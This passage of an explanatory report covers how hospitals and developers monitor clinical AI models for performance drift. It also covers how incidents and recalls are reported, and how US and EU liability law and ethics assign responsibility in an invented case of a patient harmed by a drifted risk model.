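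These percentages probably overstate how much monitoring hospitals do, because hospitals reported on themselves and could count a single test before launch as an evaluation. IHI says that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, and that no ready-made software yet tracks performance continuously, breaks it down by patient group and detects drift.

The choice of measure also matters. IHI describes a heart-failure readmission model whose AUC met the usual standard. When the oversight committee asked how often flagged patients were readmitted, it learned that most were not. In a survey, the hospital would count as having checked accuracy with either measure, but only the readmission rate among flagged patients showed how useful the alerts were to the care team.

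### Shared monitoring across hospitals

Many hospitals have too few staff or cases to monitor models well on their own, so several proposals call for pooling the work. Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* summarises a 2025 report that recommends a national data network like Sentinel, which the FDA uses to monitor the safety of medical products. For example, such a network could detect a fault affecting one model of scanner at many sites long before any single site had enough cases to detect it.

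Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* proposes a cheaper system limited to devices whose unpredictable outputs could harm patients. The system includes periodic revalidation on existing test data. This would suit a generative model that a vendor might change without notice, but it would reveal little about a locked model, which gives the same results on the same data even if the patients it is used on have changed.

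Some US states are setting up sandboxes, in which developers and hospitals can try out AI tools under supervision. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, says the industry's main obstacle is a lack of proof that the tools work (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). The University of California's health system also proposed sandboxes to the federal government in February 2026. A sandbox can produce good evidence for the months it runs, but the hospital still has to keep measuring afterwards.

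The FDA has taken a step towards shared monitoring by giving ECRI a contract to help develop a way of measuring how AI devices perform over time in the settings where clinicians use them. Schabacker announced the contract on 18 November 2026 and said ECRI was looking for US hospitals to take part. ECRI has also extended its network for reporting problems with medical devices to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports.

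Schabacker gave no timetable, budget or list of hospitals, and the contract does not oblige anyone to monitor a device. Hospitals that join will have to agree on how to define each outcome and how their analyses should handle patients whose care the device has changed. They may not need to share patient records. In the four-system sepsis study, each site ran the same analysis on its own data and shared only the results, which were enough to show how differently one model behaved across sites.

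## Responding to harm and deciding who answers for it

Suppose a company sells a hospital a model that warns staff when patients are likely to deteriorate. Laboratories then adopt a new blood test, and the model begins to underestimate risk in patients with kidney disease. By April, the developer knows from twenty hospitals' pooled results that sensitivity in these patients has fallen from 80% to 60%. In May it releases an update, but describes it in the notice only as "improved performance". The hospital postpones installing it because nobody is free to test it.

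In July a man with kidney disease arrives short of breath. The doctor considers intensive care, sees that the model puts his risk at only 8%, and sends him to an ordinary ward. His heart stops that night, and he survives with brain damage.

### What to do after suspected harm

The hospital should act before it knows whether the model contributed, because the same fault may be affecting other patients.

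1. Staff treat the injured man and examine the other inpatients with kidney disease without relying on their scores.
2. The clinical lead pauses the model, or hides its scores for patients with kidney disease if the fault seems confined to them.
3. The data team saves the model version, the inputs, the threshold and a record of what the doctor saw. It does this before anyone installs the update, and it suspends automatic deletion of logs.
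4. The team looks for other patients the fault may have affected, and warns the developer so that other hospitals can do the same.
5. A senior clinician tells the man's family what happened, including that the hospital is investigating the software.
6. The hospital reports the injury.
7. The developer and the hospital find the cause and correct it.
8. The oversight committee decides whether the model can return, and staff watch it closely for the first weeks.

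The team can look for other affected patients by running the old and new versions of the model on stored inputs. If the hospital has admitted 1,000 patients with kidney disease since the new blood test arrived, the new version might flag 50 whom the old version did not. Clinicians would read those 50 records first, then a random sample of the rest, since the new version will miss some patients too.

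This search is possible only if the hospital kept the inputs. Noori and colleagues propose a standard log called MedLog, which records the model version, inputs, output and user for every prediction and adds the outcome later. It opens a record when the software calls the model, so failed predictions are recorded too. The log can also help a hospital restrict a model precisely. In the Bern intensive care unit, 16.5% of BEACON's alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already paying close attention, so the unit stopped sending them alerts during that hour.

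### Why drift rarely appears in incident reports

The model in the example used to miss 20 of every 100 patients with kidney disease who deteriorate, and it now misses 40. A doctor who investigates one missed patient cannot tell whether the model would also have missed that person before its performance declined. The decline is visible only in the miss rate, which cannot be calculated from an incident report about a single event.

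*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. If a model predicts an 80% chance of disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the model may still be working correctly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If only 30 of 100 patients given an 80% risk have the disease, the model is badly calibrated, but none of the 70 healthy patients has an obvious reason to file a report. Doctors may also stop using an unhelpful tool without telling anyone.

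US rules require a manufacturer to report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it recurred. Babic's team says that drift does not count as an adverse event under these rules, and Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) repeat the point in *AEGIS*. That may be too absolute, because the rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or to perform as intended, and a model sold with a sensitivity of 80% arguably malfunctions if its sensitivity falls to 60%. But a developer will not know to report the drop if it never measures sensitivity after release.

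Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA a quarterly report on changes in training data, patients and conditions of use. This would capture changes that individual reports miss.

### Where reports go

A US hospital must tell the manufacturer within ten working days when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and must also tell the FDA about a death. The manufacturer normally has 30 days to report to the FDA, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Clinicians and patients may report voluntarily. In the example, reporting would start only if someone at the hospital suspected that the low score had contributed to the harm.

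A recall is a separate step in which a company corrects or removes a product that breaks FDA rules. For software, the correction is often an update, so a recalled model may stay in use.

In the European Union, device manufacturers must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or sooner after a death or a serious threat to public health. They must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. Reporting such increases is better suited to model drift than reporting on single patients, but somebody still has to recognise and count the incidents. When a manufacturer corrects a device, it sends users a field safety notice.

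Clinicians and hospitals can also report individual incidents to ECRI's problem-reporting network, which now covers AI, according to Health Data Management. The network could be especially useful for models that the FDA does not regulate as devices. A report to ECRI does not replace one that the law requires, and the network will have the same difficulty with drift unless hospitals also send in rates.

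### Counts of incidents and recalls

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) and Babic's team counted incident reports in the US system. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted recalls. The studies cover many of the same devices, so their counts cannot be added together.

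| Source | Devices covered | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues | 823 | 943 reports: 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries, 2 deaths |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* | 691 | 489 reports on 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries, 1 death |
| Reuters | 1,357 | At least 1,401 reports, of which at least 115 mention software, algorithms or programming |
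| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 182 recalls of 60 devices |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 devices recalled, half of them within 458 days of authorisation |

The report counts are a poor guide to how much harm AI causes. Both people who died in Babic's data used a blood glucose monitor, but neither report gave any sign that the device was involved in the death. One reported injury followed a false negative on a heart scan, which the company traced to a human analyst. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% didn't give its date. Nobody knows how often clinicians used each device, so a product may have many reports because it is widely used or because its manufacturer reports problems diligently.

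Two products account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. In Babic and colleagues' table, the four largest product categories together make up 82%, which does not support their statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%.

Lee's team found that 43% of AI device recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. Part of the difference may arise because many AI devices are new, and a device cleared last year cannot yet have had a late recall. The study also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, although companies would often correct drift through such updates.

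In Ren's data, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching incident report in the FDA database and no matching safety notice from any of 18 European countries. The team may have missed some matches because it searched by product name, but many recalls evidently had no visible warning in incident reports. The team also reports more recalls among devices with missing information on clinical studies, but the estimated 39% increase is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 16% decrease to 3.5 times the risk.

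Searching by hand is also slow. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that device classifications have no codes specific to AI, so researchers had to read many records to decide which qualified. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites a study in which 16% of 266 reports described actual harm, and concludes that nobody can yet estimate how often AI injures patients. None of these studies gives an estimate for drift.

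### The invented case under US law

To win a negligence claim, the injured man must prove that someone owed him a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that the failure caused his injury. The developer knew in April that the model was missing twice as many patients with kidney disease, and a reasonable company would have named that group in its notice. The hospital could defend a short delay, since installing an untested update is risky too, and the notice gave it no reason to hurry. If the hospital knew about the kidney disease problem, it would have had to restrict the model until the update was installed. A court would ask whether a reasonable doctor would have sent a breathless man to an ordinary ward, whatever the model's score. If not, the hospital would usually have to pay for the error of a doctor it employs.

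The claim could fail on causation. The model now misses 40 of every 100 such patients, and it would have missed 20 of those 40 even before the drift. There is therefore a 50% chance that the model would have caught a given missed patient before the drift. If prompt treatment prevents 70% of these cardiac arrests, the chance that the patient would have avoided the arrest without the drift is 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%. US courts generally require more than 50%, although some states compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery.

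If the hospital kept the man's inputs, the team can run the updated model on them. If the model raises an alert and staff would have responded to it, the probability rises to 70%, and the claim can succeed. The test protects the developer if the updated model also raises no alert.

Product liability concerns the product more than the maker's conduct. In most states a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design or an inadequate warning, though the tests for both often resemble negligence. Courts have disagreed about whether software sold on its own counts as a product. Federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices with the FDA's strictest form of approval, but nearly all AI devices reach the market through the less demanding 510(k) route, where that protection is much weaker. A licence can shift the cost of a claim between the developer and the hospital, but it does not usually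 bind the patient.

Jurors may focus on the doctor when deciding who is responsible for a missed diagnosis. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which mock jurors judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When AI had flagged the condition, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case, more than when the AI had missed it too. Fewer blamed the radiologist after learning how often the AI was wrong. Monitoring data could therefore help a doctor who reasonably overrides a model. The results also suggest that doctors have a legal incentive to agree with the model.

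### Court cases so far

There appears to be no published judgment on who pays when a health model's performance drifts. The closest cases concern other faults.

*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Alabama Supreme Court, 2023) concerned a 29-year-old man who had a heart screening because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. HeartWise's software listed his heart ultrasound measurements as normal, and he died weeks later of a different congenital condition. The court rejected his widow's negligence claim against HeartWise but revived her fraud claim, because she had substantial evidence that he relied on the company's statements about its programme. It also revived her negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors on procedural grounds.

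Bettelheim (2026) writes in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer escaped liability because its licence left medical decisions to doctors, but does not mention the fraud claim. That claim matters for monitoring because a developer that keeps advertising an accuracy it knows is out of date might face a similar one.

In 2021 Acclarent announced that it had added AI to TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Two patients who had strokes say in Texas lawsuits that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies this, and its owner says there is no credible evidence of a link. Both suits were continuing in February 2026. According to Reuters, the FDA received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before the change and at least 100 in the years after. These reports are unconfirmed, and without the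 number of operations, the rise cannot show that the AI made surgery more dangerous.

Evidence can be hard to get even before a suit begins. Bishop's *AI Litigation Update* describes a 2023 case in which a patient asked a Texas court for evidence from Acclarent before filing any claim.

### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defects in their products, expressly including software, without proof of fault. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not, for example, a longer wait after a clinic double-books an appointment. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 law, and it is unclear when a retrained version of an older model would count as a new product.

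If the man in the example lives in the EU and the directive covers the model, he must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. If a product is meant to prevent harm, courts must consider any failure to prevent it. A product is not defective just because a better version exists.

The developer could argue that the model was sound when sold and that the new blood test came later. This defence fails if the defect comes from something within the manufacturer's control, either software or a lack of updates needed for safety. A manufacturer that can still supply updates has control, so its control can last for years after the sale.

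The skipped update complicates the claim, because the directive's preamble says that a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing update if it supplied one and the owner did not install it. The developer would rely on this. The man could reply that the May notice hid the danger, and that the software was defective whether or not an update existed. The text does not settle which argument should win. His case would have been stronger if he had been injured in April, before the update existed.

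If the developer is liable, the hospital's delay does not reduce what the developer owes the patient, and no licence term can exclude the patient's claim. The developer may try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law, which also governs negligence claims against the hospital or doctor.

Once the claimant has shown that his claim is plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as the April results. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the model was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut either presumption. These rules would make the April results easier to obtain, but a 35% chance that drift made the difference might still not be enough for his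 claim to succeed.

A hospital that builds a model for its own use counts as a manufacturer, though a public hospital might dispute that it uses the model commercially. Anyone who substantially modifies a model outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back into service also counts as a manufacturer, so a hospital that retrains a purchased model without permission could take on the developer's liability.

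### Who ought to answer

The law decides who pays, but people disagree about who deserves the blame. The case for blaming the developer is that it profits from the model, controls the updates and can compare results across hospitals. In the example, it also knew about the danger before anyone else. The argument is weaker for faults that only the hospital can see. Profit alone is a poor test, since a university that gives a model away can cause the same injury.

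A hospital chooses the model, sets the threshold and sees the outcomes, so it should answer for ignoring a clear warning or for buying a model it could not check. But making poorly funded hospitals pay for every fault could take money from patient care, and they would still lack the developer's data.

The case for holding the doctor responsible is persuasive if the man plainly needed intensive care, because the doctor examined him and could have overruled the score. It does not extend to the drift, which no doctor could have noticed from a few patients a week. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system they barely control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

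In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI tool they used as intended harms a patient. It also wants hospitals to answer for errors made by tools they require doctors to use. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the AMA gives developers, health organisations and physicians distinct responsibilities. That division is sensible, but broad legal protection could cover the doctor in the example even if he ignored obvious symptoms. The AMA represents doctors, and other groups also defend their own interests. For example, the device makers' trade group opposes monitoring duties that do not depend on a product's risk.

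Responsibility could also be shared. Under enterprise liability, the hospital, or the hospital and developer together, would pay for injuries from the system without the patient having to prove who erred. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Utah is considering shared liability, and that a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there has bought malpractice insurance.

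A no-fault fund would go further by paying injured patients without blaming anyone, as the US vaccine injury programme does with money from a tax on each dose. But the fund would still have to decide which injuries the model caused. Of the 40 missed patients in the example, drift accounts for 20, and without stored inputs nobody can tell which 20, so the fund could pay all 40 half the usual amount. The fund would also need to charge developers more if they do not monitor their models, because a flat fee would give careful companies no advantage over careless ones.

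The best approach in this example is probably to let the man recover full compensation from one well-insured party, then divide the cost according to what each party knew and could have done. The developer would then pay most of it. If the notice in May had been clearer, the hospital would have paid much of the developer's share.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly answer for a machine's actions. People are responsible for a machine only if they can adequately predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning after release changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator has enough control to be blamed fairly. Yet society is unlikely to give up such machines.

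Critics have disputed different parts of this argument. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap, because people can still demand explanations and impose duties after an unpredictable error. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that year that there are several gaps, including gaps in blame and in public accountability, and that they need different remedies. Peter Königs has questioned whether such gaps would be much of a problem.

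The argument does not fit most of the models described so far, because they are locked and do not change their own rules. The developer of a locked model cannot predict which patient it will fail, but can predict that it will become less accurate and can arrange to detect the decline. Not doing so is an ordinary human failure. The argument is stronger for a model that retrains itself daily.

Some patients would be harmed even if everyone did their job. In a small group of patients, it may take more than four years to record enough events to detect a modest decline in the model's performance, and some will be injured before then. Nobody would deserve blame for those injuries, but the hospital would still owe the patients an explanation, and someone could owe them money. Because compensation need not depend on blame, Matthias's responsibility gap is narrower than it first appears.

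### When a developer's duty ends

US courts may require a company to warn users about a danger it discovers after a sale, if the risk is serious enough and the company can identify those users. Courts do not usually require the company to update or recall the product unless a regulator orders a recall. A company that retires a model can therefore meet much of its duty by giving hospitals early notice, listing the known faults and saying when monitoring will stop.

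The EU directive's liability rules give companies a reason to supply updates, though the directive does not require them to. Claims generally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A manufacturer may still have control of a product after announcing the end of support if it could still supply an update.

A company that has failed can't update its model or pay compensation. When Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants, more than 350 people had one. A risk model is easier to replace than an implant, but a hospital may be unable to repair it without the parameters and code. A purchasing contract can require the developer to deposit these with a third party and to keep insurance that covers claims made after the developer closes. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, patients in the EU can claim from the importer under the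 EU Product Liability Directive. If no liable party can pay, the directive allows countries to use compensation schemes but does not require them to.

Researchers who publish a model openly cannot recall every copy. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such a model into a product it sells is liable for the product. The researchers still have a moral duty to describe the model's limits and to publish serious faults they find. A hospital that adopts the model takes over its maintenance, and should use the model only if it can do that work.

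The developer still has a duty to warn users who refuse an update. The warning should identify the affected patients and the danger of waiting, and the developer should check that someone responsible has read it. A hospital may have a good reason to refuse, since an update that helps one hospital can make a model worse at another. If the old version is dangerous, the developer can set a date for switching it off, but a sudden shutdown could leave wards without a fallback.

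### Does liability encourage monitoring?

In principle, the threat of paying for injuries makes monitoring worthwhile. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that it is negligent to skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose monitoring costs one hospital $50,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $2 million injury from 4% to 2%. Monitoring then costs more than the $40,000 expected loss it prevents, so the hospital is not negligent under this test if it doesn't monitor. But if the developer can monitor twenty such hospitals for $200,000 a year, it prevents an expected loss of $800,000 and would be negligent not to do so.

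Liability can also discourage a company from checking how well its model works. In the example, the April results are the best evidence against the developer. A company that had never calculated sensitivity by group could say that it did not know of a problem. Negligence law partly addresses this, because a company can be liable for what it should have known, but that is harder to prove than what it did know.

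Some rules reduce the legal risk of investigating and fixing problems. US federal courts do not generally accept repairs made after an injury as proof of negligence, though this rule would not cover the May update, which came before the injury. A 2005 law keeps certain analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations out of court. Such protection encourages candour, but it can also keep useful evidence from an injured patient, so it should not extend to the underlying records.

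Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect it never noticed, so ignorance protects it less. It can avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but not because it failed to look. The disclosure rule is weaker because it covers only evidence the company already has, so a company that collected no results has none to disclose. A legal duty to measure performance at fixed intervals would close that gap, because missing results would itself be a breach.
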